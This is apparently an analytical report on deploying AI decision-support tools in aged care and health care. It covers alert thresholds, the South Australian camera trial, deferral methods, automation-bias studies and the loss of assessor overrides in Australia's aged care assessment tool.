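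The load on staff still looked heavy, because a hospital would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases varied from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, even though every site had tuned the model beforehand. A patient who scored 30 would set off an alert at the first site but not the second, so a provider that copies another's threshold could get a very different number of alerts.

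Part of the burden comes from the software recalculating each patient's score every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, preprint) compared two ways of counting alerts across the same 31,951 hospital stays. There were six false alerts for each true one when counted by patient, and 24 when counted by prediction. The second figure is probably closer to what a nurse at the screen would experience. A provider that reads "14.5% of alerts are correct" in a vendor's brochure should ask whether that was counted by patient or by prediction.

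Muting is the usual remedy for too many alerts. Wong and colleagues recommend it, and found that an eight-hour silence after each alert substantially cut the number of alerts but did not make them more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues modelled the same silence, the software became little better than chance at predicting who would develop sepsis. They suggest that an early false alarm can silence a correct alert due a few hours later. Their study used the untuned version of the model in a single health system, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere, but a home that mutes alerts should check the ones it has silenced.

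The results by age matter most for aged care. Specificity was 91% for patients aged 34 to 69 but only 68% for those over 69, so nearly a third of the older patients without sepsis set off an alert during their stay. An aged care home that planned its staffing from the figure for all adults would badly underestimate the work of responding to alerts.

A second check by software could remove some false alarms before they reach a nurse. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a system in which a language model reads the clinical notes only for patients whose sepsis score is close to the alert threshold. The paper reports fewer false alarms, and similar performance in a test on new patients. But a second program that reads the notes won't help much if they are wrong or lack detail.

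The three-hospital network in the preprint also ran the software silently at first, which any provider could do. Staff saw no alerts while the researchers counted how many there would have been.

### The South Australian camera trial

A South Australian trial of AI cameras produced far more alerts than its planners expected. SA Health, the state's health department, ran the trial from March 2021 to March 2022 at Mount Pleasant hospital's aged care service and at Northgate House, a specialist residential mental health service. The consultancy PwC evaluated it.

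Cameras and microphones covered the common areas and, with consent, residents' bedrooms. According to InnovationAus' *‘Botched’ aged care AI camera trial generates 12,000 false alerts*, 41 of the 57 residents or their guardians consented. The software looked for falls, screams and calls for help, and texted an off-site monitoring centre, which then phoned the home. The operators did not view any footage, as Alalouff reported for the security trade site IFSEC Insider, so they could not filter out false alerts before they called.

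SA Health and the two sites expected about ten false alerts a day but got about three times as many, more than 12,000 over the year, according to iTnews' *South Australia's aged care AI trial produced 12,000 false alarms*. For 57 residents, that is roughly six times the rate on the invented home's sensitive setting.

Care workers often drop to one knee beside a resident, and many of the alerts occurred because the software classified this movement as a fall. In October 2021 the project introduced a separate "sit fall" alert to recognise crouching, but false alerts then rose sharply because kneeling also triggered it.

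The system also missed most real events. It detected less than 2% of them between July and December 2021 and 22% in the last three months, after several rounds of adjustment. By then staff could no longer respond to every alert, and at least one unanswered alert was for a real fall.

InDaily's *Thousands of false alerts in 'botched' aged care CCTV trial* (2022) lists other concerns that staff raised. Answering false alerts took time from residents' care and delayed medicines. An alert labelled "violence" seemed to imply abuse by care workers, and the project later renamed it "assist". Partway through, the project let staff pause the system to cope with the demand, but it would report no falls while paused.

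PwC found no evidence that the system had made care better or worse. Most residents were unconcerned by the false alerts, and some were comforted by the extra attention. PwC didn't assess the technology's capability, and cautioned that the project may have allowed too little time to adapt it to aged care. The trial is therefore better evidence about how to introduce an alert system than about what today's cameras can detect.

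The Parliament of South Australia's *Aged-Care CCTV Trial* (2022) reports that the state and federal governments together spent $839,564 against a budget of $785,000, and that the system was no longer operating by September 2022. The planners had a sensible limit for false alerts, but the trial ran for its full 12 months at about three times that limit. A limit on alerts is useful only if somebody is required to act when the tool exceeds it, so exceeding the limit is a matter for tool escalation.

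### Triggers other than a score

A threshold can't catch a case where the score itself is wrong, or where there isn't one. For these cases the provider needs triggers that don't depend on the number. The invented home might write four:

| Trigger | When it applies | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disagreement | A staff member thinks a resident is unwell, but her score is low | The registered nurse examines her within the hour |
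| Missing data | A resident has no score, or no observations since yesterday | The nurse takes observations before she uses the list |
| Unfamiliar case | The resident differs in an important way from the people the vendor tested the tool on | The nurse checks her each day, whatever the score |
| Objection | The resident or her family disputes the result | The nurse reviews the decision that day and tells them the outcome |

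The disagreement trigger applies only when the score is low and a care worker is worried, because nobody will see the resident unless the rule requires it. When the score is high, the nurse will see the resident anyway, even if she thinks the resident is fine. Care workers must be able to use this trigger without explaining what the software got wrong.

Missing data can leave many patients without a usable score. The developer of the Epic model advised hospitals not to rely on scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, between 10% and 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria in that hour without a blood count, so they had no usable score before their sepsis began. The same problem arises in aged care when a resident returns from hospital on a Friday afternoon with no recent notes. The software should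 show her score as missing, because a blank that drops to the bottom of a sorted list looks like a low risk.

To recognise an unfamiliar case, staff need to know whom the vendor tested the tool on. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Safety Scenario* (2025) on medical images asks clinicians to confirm that the developer trained and tested a tool on data that match their patients, equipment and the body part being imaged. It also warns that rare conditions may be difficult for such tools. The review *Applications of artificial intelligence in non–small cell lung cancer* recommends that software decline to answer when a case is unlike its training data, and that an expert take over. An aged care home can't assume that its software does this, but it can at least list the obvious exceptions, such as a 50-year-old resident with a brain injury when the vendor tested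 only people over 65.

Relatives often know what is normal for a resident, so their objection to a score can be good evidence that it is wrong. A clinician can then re-examine the resident. Some families will object to the home using the software at all, and the manager should answer that objection.

These triggers also take nursing time. If six residents count as unfamiliar cases and the nurse spends 10 minutes a day on each, that adds an hour to the 43 minutes for the strict setting. The home should count this time in the same time budget as the alerts, and narrow any trigger that fires every day for half of the residents.

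### Calibrated confidence

Some software can automatically refer a case to a clinician. The simplest kind estimates how likely its output is to be correct and refers any case where that estimate falls below a set level. This works only if the estimates are *calibrated*, meaning that outputs given 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

The threshold doesn't work if the tool underestimates its chance of error. Suppose the home's threshold is 1% and the software estimates a 0.5% chance of error, so nobody reviews the output. If the true chance is 3%, each skipped review saves 10 minutes of nursing time but loses an expected benefit worth 30 minutes.

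A score from 0 to 100 isn't necessarily a probability. The sepsis score, for example, only ranks patients by risk. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) argues that, for models that process medical images and text together, governance guidance now calls for a probability that existing research can't supply. A chatbot's claim to be "95% sure" is therefore no basis for skipping a review unless somebody has checked how often such claims are right.

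To do a basic check itself, a provider can group past outputs by their stated confidence and count how many in each group were right. This takes many cases. If the home checks 300 outputs and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%, the threshold it was trying to test. Ten daily scores for each of 30 residents would be less informative than one score for each of 300 residents, because a resident's notes change little from day to day. A small home will probably need to pool its results with other homes or ask the vendor for figures from similar homes.

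### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a method that turns a model's output into a set of plausible answers, with a known error rate. For the deterioration tool and a tolerated error rate of 10%, it would work roughly like this:

1. The developer takes past residents whose outcomes are known and whose records did not help to build the model.
2. For each of them, the developer measures how badly the model's output fitted what really happened.
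3. The developer finds the level of misfit that 90% of these residents stayed below.
4. For a new resident, the software keeps every answer, "stable" or "deteriorating", whose misfit would be below that level.

If one answer remains, staff can use it. If both remain, the software can't distinguish them at this error rate, so the case goes to the nurse. If neither remains, the resident is unlike the earlier ones, which is also a reason to send her to the nurse.

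The set will contain the true answer at least 90% of the time if new cases come from the same mix as the earlier ones (if they are "exchangeable"), as *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* explains. In multiple sclerosis, *Conformal prediction enables disease course prediction and allows individualized diagnostic uncertainty* calibrated the method on 5,771 hospital visits by 720 patients and found an error rate very close to the one the researchers had chosen.

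That assumption seriously limits the guarantee's use in aged care. If a vendor calibrates its tool on hospital patients, the guarantee doesn't apply to a home where staff record observations once a week. The guarantee is also an average across residents. Suppose the sets are right for 108 of 120 residents, or 90%. They could be right for 104 of the 108 who speak fluent English and only four of the 12 who don't.

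Prediction sets can also include too many answers to be useful. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared such sets with the labels that several experts gave the same images. The sets reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones. In a care home, the surplus answers would lead to extra hand-overs, and the nurse would again have a long list of residents to check.

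When the set contains both answers, staff need to know what to do next. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, a study of lung cancer treatment, takes an ambiguous result to mean that the measurements are inconclusive, and suggests closer monitoring or more tests before any change in treatment. *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* similarly recommends fixed responses to an "uncertain" output, such as a laboratory test or a referral to a specialist. The invented home could have the nurse repeat the resident's observations after two hours.

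### Learned deferral

*MPD²-Router* (2026), a paper on glaucoma screening, distinguishes abstaining, where a tool hands over every uncertain case, from deferring, which also takes into account whether the clinician is likely to do better. In learned deferral, the developer uses records of how the software and human experts performed so that the system can estimate who is more likely to be right about a particular case. According to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), Madras and colleagues presented the approach in 2018 as a way to improve joint accuracy and fairness, and Mozannar and Sontag gave it a more rigorous mathematical basis in 2020.

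Suppose the software has a 4% chance of error on one case and the clinician has a 3% chance. If the harm from an error, H, is equivalent to 2,000 minutes, deferring to the clinician prevents an expected 20 minutes' worth of harm and takes 10 minutes, so the case should go to her. On a harder case, both have a 10% chance of error, so deferring would not reduce the expected harm. A rule that defers every case where the software's chance of error is above 5% would wrongly leave the first case to the software and send the second to the clinician.

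*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026), a preprint, describes a system that can decide alone, hand the image to a human expert, or take a third option and hand it over with the AI's guidance. The system outperformed the experts alone, the AI alone and experts who always saw the AI's guidance. But it depends on records of human readers' decisions about the same images. Few aged care homes are likely to have similar records for deterioration, so for now the method looks better suited to hospital imaging.

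A large Dutch study of breast screening used the simpler approach, in which the AI's confidence alone determines whether clinicians read a case. Verboom and colleagues applied it to 41,469 mammograms taken from 15,522 women between 2003 and 2018 (AuntMinnie, *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*). When the AI was confident, it decided whether to recall a woman for more tests, and two radiologists read the remaining mammograms. This approach found 6.6 cancers and recalled 23.7 women per 1,000 examinations, similar to having two radiologists read everything (Healthcare in Europe). It reduced the radiologists' reading work by 38.1% (Diagnostic Imaging, 2025).

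These are good results, but the researchers calculated them from old records, and no woman's care depended on the AI. One of them said in a release from RSNA, the North American radiology society, that screening isn't yet at the point where women could go home without a radiologist looking at their images.

### How clinicians respond to a hand-over

Calculations from old records usually assume that when software passes a case to a clinician, the clinician decides as they would have without the software. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 American hospital clinicians. Each treated nine written cases based on real patients whose shortness of breath was caused by pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or some combination of these.

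The clinicians did the first three cases without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of two versions of an AI tool for the other six. One version showed all of its predictions. The other withheld the wrong ones, along with a few correct ones to make it realistic, and displayed the message "the model defers to you". The results below are for the diagnoses where the tool was wrong or withheld its prediction.

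| | No AI | All predictions shown | Doubtful predictions withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the doubtful predictions brought unneeded treatments back to about the level without AI, but clinicians still missed about as many needed treatments as when they saw every prediction. Clinicians who got no prediction about pneumonia, for example, seem to have treated it less often when the patient had it, even though each had ticked a box to confirm that a withheld prediction didn't indicate whether a condition was present. The researchers suggest that some took the message as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, or gave more weight to the diagnoses they could still see.

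The study used written cases, so the effect may be weaker at the bedside, where more is at stake. Everyone did the unaided cases first, so the comparison with unaided work also isn't fully randomised. In an exploratory analysis, missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. Experience may help, but the experienced group also contained more doctors and older clinicians.

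For an aged care home, the main danger is probably that a nurse will read "no score available" as "nothing wrong". A better message would include a task, such as "No reliable score for Mrs Adler. Take a full set of observations now." The study didn't test that wording. The home could try it for a month and count how often nurses take the observations.

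## Whether human review catches the errors

Sending a software output to a clinician protects a resident only if the clinician notices when the output is wrong. The case for human review makes five assumptions about her:

- She has the *information* that would show the output was wrong.
- She has the *time* to look at it.
- She has the *skill* to interpret it.
- She has the *independence* to form her own view after seeing the software's.
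- She has the *authority* to change the result.

If each of the five assumptions held for 80% of wrong outputs, independently of the others, the nurse would correct only about 33% of them (0.8 to the fifth power). In practice the assumptions are linked, because a nurse who is short of time is probably more likely to rely on the software. Her authority depends on the rules she works under, but researchers have tested the other four assumptions in experiments.

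### Information

A night nurse at the invented home would have to open the incident log to learn that the daily summary leaves out a fall. But even clinicians who have the right information in front of them often follow the software.

In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) tested 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant assessed ten past patients and rated from 0 to 10 how concerned they were that the patient was heading for an emergency. Everyone saw the vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, the software added a predicted percentage, notes on the relevant data, both or neither.

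Accurate AI predictions improved nurses' performance by 50% to 60%, and the most misleading ones worsened it by more than 100%, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). These are relative changes, so they don't show how many patients the nurses would have missed. The notes made little difference, even when they didn't support the prediction. Rayo said the prediction, a solid red bar, "swept everything else away".

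*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment by Jabbour and colleagues that had a similar result. Systematically biased advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect.

An explanation beside the deterioration score therefore probably won't make a wrong score much easier to catch. However, the nurses in the Ohio study couldn't examine anybody. A nurse in an aged care home can go and look at the resident, and would usually learn more from that than from a note on a screen.

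### Time

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the percentage was above 25%. In another 29, correct advice led them to fix a mistake. The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so wrong advice must have misled the experts more than 7% of the times it was given.

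Time pressure didn't change the 7% figure, but the experts' estimates seemed less accurate when they had to hurry. This is weak evidence, because the sample was too small for more than descriptive statistics. We also can't learn much from it about a nurse who approves a score every three seconds, since she has no time to form a judgement that the software could overturn.

### Skill

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the study with the clearest figures on experience, by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

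| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the best group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The researchers invented the suggestions, so the study measures how people respond to apparent AI advice, not how well any real product works.

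*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, compared people's answers before and after they saw the AI's. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8. Among students, the gain was 13.0 points and the loss was 9.6. Assuming these effects don't depend on the tool's accuracy, a tool would raise the whole group's average accuracy if it were right more than about 26% of the time, and students' average accuracy if it were right more than about 42% of the time. But an average treats all errors alike, and one missed infection can do more harm than several unnecessary checks.

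In one study, 223 doctors and nurses judged whether wounds showed maceration (skin damage from too much moisture), a common task in aged care. According to Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, correct AI advice raised the odds of a correct answer about tenfold, while incorrect advice reduced accuracy. Staff with longer experience were less likely to follow bad advice. *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* points out that the least qualified staff may gain most from the software and are also most likely to accept its mistakes. In an aged care home, such a staff member could be a new graduate who is the only nurse on duty at night.

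None of these experiments appears to have tested care workers in an aged care home. Tajima tried to address part of this gap with a simulation, which suggested that a tool would need to be at least 89% accurate to keep a novice nurse's errors on complex tasks below 10%. But the simulation's data on how much people rely on AI came from members of the public predicting the results of speed dates. Tajima describes the thresholds as illustrative, and a home shouldn't adopt 89% as a standard.

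### Loss of skill

Skilled reviewers may become less skilled after AI software is introduced. The best-known evidence is a study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Zhou (2025) reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that detects possible growths during colonoscopies. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

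The study was observational, so something other than lost skill could explain the drop. The later patients included fewer women and more people under sedation. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but Zhou thinks some distortion probably remains. The researchers also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The average number of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

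Another figure makes the result hard to interpret. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports a detection rate of 25.3% for examinations with the software, below the 28.4% that doctors achieved unaided before it arrived. Either the doctors had lost so much skill that the software couldn't make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

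Later work has not settled whether doctors lose skill when they use detection software. The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) reports that in a three-year Japanese study, detection rates kept improving even when doctors worked without the software. In the same data, however, doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without the software as with it, and the letter suggests that the software may distract them with trivial growths. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the evidence on lost skill inconsistent and mentions a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss.

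For the invented home, the equivalent would be a nurse who gets worse at noticing a subtle decline because the score usually flags it for her. Nobody seems to have measured this. The home could have nurses do one round a week without the score and record which residents worry them, which would give the nurses practice and provide some evidence.

### Independence

Training and good intentions may not keep a reviewer independent. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from mid-2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

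Doctors offered error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. The gap was probably larger on the three cases with flawed advice. About 70% of participants consulted the tool, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none, but Jabbour and colleagues' 2025 study of hospital clinicians suggests that it can be.

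The reviewer's independence also depends on where their other evidence comes from. If the nurse checks a resident's deterioration score against the daily summary, which left out the resident's drowsiness, the score and summary may agree because both are based on the same incomplete notes. Asking the care worker who helped the resident at lunch is a much better check.

### Clinicians and tools together

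The experiments with planted errors show what happens when the software is wrong. Most tools are right most of the time, so a provider also needs to know whether the clinician and the tool do better together than either does alone.

Tajima's paper includes a formula that helps here. If the clinician follows the tool in a share R of cases, the expected error rate of the two together is

R × (tool's error rate) + (1 − R) × (clinician's error rate).

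Suppose the tool is wrong in 10% of cases and the nurse in 20%, and she follows the tool 70% of the time whether it is right or wrong. Together they are wrong in 13% of cases, which is better than the nurse alone but worse than the tool alone. The combined error rate is a weighted average of the two individual rates, so it can never be lower than both.

To make fewer errors than the tool, a reviewer has to override it mainly when it is wrong. If the tool makes ten errors in 100 cases, and the reviewer corrects six but changes two right answers to wrong ones, the total falls to six. If she corrects three and introduces eight, it rises to 15.

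Some clinicians override AI mainly when it is wrong. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, which covered children with brittle bones, found 86 instances in which at least five radiologists disagreed with the AI, and the radiologists were right in 76 of them. A single radiologist would probably do less well than the group. In a randomised lung pathology trial, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 observations met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, radiologists who used a language model changed 128 of 500 diagnoses, and 104 of the changes were correct.

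Other clinicians have detected fewer cases with an AI tool's help than the tool detected alone. In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, the software detected 81.7% of cases of a bowel obstruction in children. Three radiologists detected 49.7% without it and 47.6% with it, so they seem to have rejected many of its correct findings. They raised fewer false alarms than the software, but a missed obstruction is an emergency.

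Results for language models tend to fall between the two. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomised 50 doctors to work with or without GPT-4, now an old model. Doctors scored 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points above the doctors without it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, used a version designed for collaboration and got better results. Their 70 doctors scored 82% or 85% with the AI, depending on whether the doctor or the AI went first, compared with 75% without it. The paper reports the AI's score alone as 87% in one place and 90% in another, but the AI's lead over the doctors who used it wasn't statistically significant.

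A good tool usually improves a clinician's results, but it's much less certain that adding a clinician improves on the tool alone. These studies used images and written cases, so the software had nearly all the information the clinician had. A nurse who knows the resident has more to add than the clinicians in these studies did.

### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 such policies. Green argues that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies expect of them. He concludes that the policies make things worse by giving false reassurance. An agency can adopt a faulty tool on the grounds that a person will check it, and then both the agency and the vendor can avoid responsibility when the tool fails. Green would require the agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed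 oversight works, and submit the justification and the evidence to public review.

Health care has similar incentives. Australia puts software that only makes recommendations in a lower risk class, based on the same promise that a human will review its output. A vendor can answer a board's questions about accuracy by pointing out that the nurse always has the final say.

Weak review can be worthwhile for a tool the home already uses. A nurse who catches one error in ten still prevents some harm, and under the threshold formula, that justifies her time if the harm is serious enough. But Green is mainly concerned with the decision to adopt a tool. If the board would have rejected the tool without the promise of review, it should compare having the tool and a weak reviewer with having no tool.

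Green's claim about human ability may also be too broad for health care. The radiologists who disagreed with the fracture software were usually right, and a nurse can examine a resident, whereas an official often has only a file. But this is a reason to measure how well a particular group of reviewers catches errors, which is close to what Green asks for. His proposal still allows human review, and it seems right that the provider should have to show that its reviewers are effective. Public approval would be excessive for a single aged care home, although the home could share its evidence with the residents' consumer advisory body.

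### Ways to improve review

Warning signals have some of the best evidence. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors trained in AI who could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's overall benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light based on the average verdict of three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true effect could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. Deliberate errors may also be easier for other models to detect than the mistakes language models naturally share.

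Researchers have also tested *judging before seeing the output*. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who gave their own answer first scored 82%, and those who saw the AI first scored 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. The doctors who saw the AI first did significantly better on final diagnoses and next steps. But the AI was usually right and the researchers hadn't planted errors, so the trial provides little evidence on whether judging first protects against bad advice. At handover, a nurse could still note whom she is worried about before she opens the software's scores. This takes a minute and shows where she and the software disagree.

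A second reader can catch what the first one missed if the two work independently. Two nurses who each catch half of the errors would catch 75% between them if their misses were unrelated, but only 50% if they missed the same ones. Software can lose its independence too. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but found signs that the answer influenced it anyway. A home that uses a program as a second reader should not show it the nurse's conclusion. Breast screening programmes can pay for two radiologists, but a home with one nurse at night can't ask for a second opinion on every score.

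*Planted test errors* are outputs that someone has deliberately made wrong to see whether reviewers notice. Airport security does this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The clinical experiments show that planted errors can measure how well people review, but there seems to be no trial of whether regular testing makes clinicians more alert. Morey and colleagues recommend measuring how people and AI perform together on cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly. A provider could use planted errors to do this.

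The invented home should use a training copy of its records so that no false information affects a real resident's care. If nurses caught eight of 20 planted errors, the home would estimate their catch rate at 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 64%. A test of this size can show that the home's reviews are far from perfect, but it is too small to compare two nurses.

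*Limits on cases per hour* have less support than one might expect. In the tumour-cell experiment, which tested time pressure rather than a limit, pressure made errors larger but no more frequent. A limit would still prevent 120 approvals in six minutes. The doctors in Everett and colleagues' study took more than ten minutes per case, but the diagnoses were difficult, so that figure isn't a guide for routine scores.

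None of these trials tested whether recording reasons makes reviewers more careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, so recording reasons might help. But a form that asks for a reason only when the nurse disagrees could encourage her to agree without checking carefully, because agreeing would be less work. The home could also ask for a reason in a random sample of the cases where she agrees.

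### How to read an override rate

The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers replace, depends on both the tool and the reviewers, though managers often treat it as a sign of how well the tool works. A perfect reviewer would override every wrong output and no others, so the override rate would equal the tool's error rate.

An override rate near zero could mean that the tool is nearly always right, that nurses accept whatever it produces, or that they aren't allowed to change it. A rate near 100% could mean that the tool is useless for these residents, or that nurses with alert fatigue dismiss it without looking. *Deciding with the machine*, a nursing commentary, describes a novice who delays reporting a patient's decline because the system hasn't flagged anything. The override rate wouldn't include this mistake, because there was no alert to override.

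Even a moderate override rate doesn't show whether reviewers are catching errors. Suppose two nurses each review 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong, and each overrides ten, a rate of 1%. One nurse overrides ten wrong outputs and catches half of the errors, while the other overrides ten correct outputs, catching no errors and adding ten.

To tell the two nurses apart, the home has to find out what happened to residents after both the overridden and the accepted outputs. Checking a random sample of accepted outputs would be slow, because if the tool were wrong 2% of the time, 50 outputs would contain only about one error. It makes more sense to start with the residents who went to hospital soon after a nurse accepted a low score.

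## Whether the reviewer may change the result: the Australian aged care assessment tool

A clinician who notices a wrong output can protect the person only if she has the authority to do something about it. That authority consists of four separate powers:

- *Correcting the inputs* means changing the information the software used and running it again.
- *Asking for review* means getting someone else to look at the decision.
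- *Substituting a decision* means replacing the software's result even though the inputs are right. This is the power people usually mean by an override.
- *Stopping the tool* means suspending it for everyone.

These powers fix different faults. If a nurse typed 85 kilograms for a resident who weighs 58, correcting the number is enough. If the weight is right but the software still recommends too large a dose, she needs the power to substitute her own decision. If the software recommends too large a dose for every small resident, someone has to stop its use.

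Assessors using the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) can correct its inputs, and people can ask for a review, but nobody can substitute their own decision for the tool's. It is a government tool, and its assessors work for organisations under federal contract, so no provider chose it or can change it. *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, by the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), describes the algorithm as rules-based. *Dot points on override* (2026), a set of internal papers from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law, describes it similarly. Even with a rules-based algorithm, the tool's results count as AI-supported decisions.

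### From an interview to a funding level

Support at Home, a federal program that began in November 2025, pays for care that helps older people stay in their own homes. An application goes through these steps:

1. An assessor interviews the older person and records answers about her mobility, thinking, daily tasks and circumstances. Where relevant, the assessor also uses some of 11 clinically validated tests, such as scales for depression and incontinence.
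2. The classification algorithm considers what the person can do, how well existing help meets her needs, and "compounding factors" that make her situation more complex than that of people with similar abilities.
3. The algorithm gives her one of eight funding levels, a place in an entry-level home support program, or a finding that she isn't eligible.
4. For Support at Home, a separate algorithm sets her priority, which affects how long she waits.
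5. An assessment delegate, who has the legal power to approve services, issues the decision.

Funding ranges from $10,731 a year at level 1 to $78,106 at level 8, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. A result one level too low can therefore cost someone about $5,300 to $20,000 a year. A wrong priority can do harm even when the level is right. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) reports one family's complaint to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies. The family said their mother faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite substantial needs from a progressive neurological disease.

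Nobody outside the department can say how well the levels match people's needs. The article in the Hindustan Times explains that the best way to build such a tool is to assess many people, record the care they need, and check whether that care produces good results. It found no public evidence that anyone did this. Instead, experts used the answers to estimate how much support someone would need. The article also argues that the error rates of the 11 tests compound when the tool combines them, though this isn't certain because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

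### How assessors lost the override

In early guidance, the department promised assessors that they could override the tool's result, as Liao reported in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. Officials redacted much of the released papers, but the remaining text shows part of how the override disappeared.

The department collected 22,002 assessments in a three-month trial in 2023. Taylor Fry, a consultancy, then reviewed whether the data were good enough to build a system that would run alongside human funding decisions. It advised that such systems should operate for a period before they affect funding. The review's scope did not include whether the algorithm could replace a human decision-maker.

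The trial also collected little data on some measures. Fewer than 3% of participants completed the depression scale or either incontinence scale, probably because most didn't meet the criteria for them. In the first half of the trial, very few completed the cognition tests, including one designed for Aboriginal people.

Taylor Fry had assumed that a person would make the decision, but by October 2025 the department was preparing to remove that step. On 14 October, officials said that delegates were legally required to follow the criteria in the Aged Care Rules. The department planned to tell assessors on 31 October, the day before the program began, not to use the override to change someone's ongoing level, for example from 3 to 4. They could still use it to recommend residential care or short-term help, such as end-of-life care.

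Officials also drafted answers to questions they expected. One question began, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The draft answer was that the algorithm used data from more than 22,000 assessments, and that assessors would exercise their judgement when they completed the form. Another question was whether assessors could override results for First Nations people. The draft answer was no, although assessors should consider culturally appropriate tests.

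The officials cited the law and consistent treatment of older people as reasons for the change. They read section 81-10 of the Rules as setting the criteria for each level and not allowing a delegate to approve a different level. The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, later concluded that the department had set up a legal framework without understanding important parts of it, and that it might still not understand them (Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*).

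The override function itself stayed in the software, which still prompts assessors for a reason when they use the function. The department planned to monitor its use and raise any misuse with the assessment organisations.

IAT assessors have a function in the software that the law doesn't let them use. An earlier federal system had the opposite problem. In 2022 a change in the law gave officials more discretion over whether to cancel a job seeker's payments, but the software kept cancelling them automatically because nobody had updated it to let officials use that discretion. The error went unnoticed until September 2023, and the employment department then took almost ten months to pause the cancellations, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*.

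### Why the review figures aren't an error rate

Between November 2025 and early June 2026, people made 989 requests for review, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old system, according to Liao. That is roughly ten times as many requests per month. By early June the department had finalised 606 of the 989 requests.

| Outcome | Requests |
| --- | --- |
| Department affirmed the decision | 92 |
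| Department varied the decision or set it aside | 132 |
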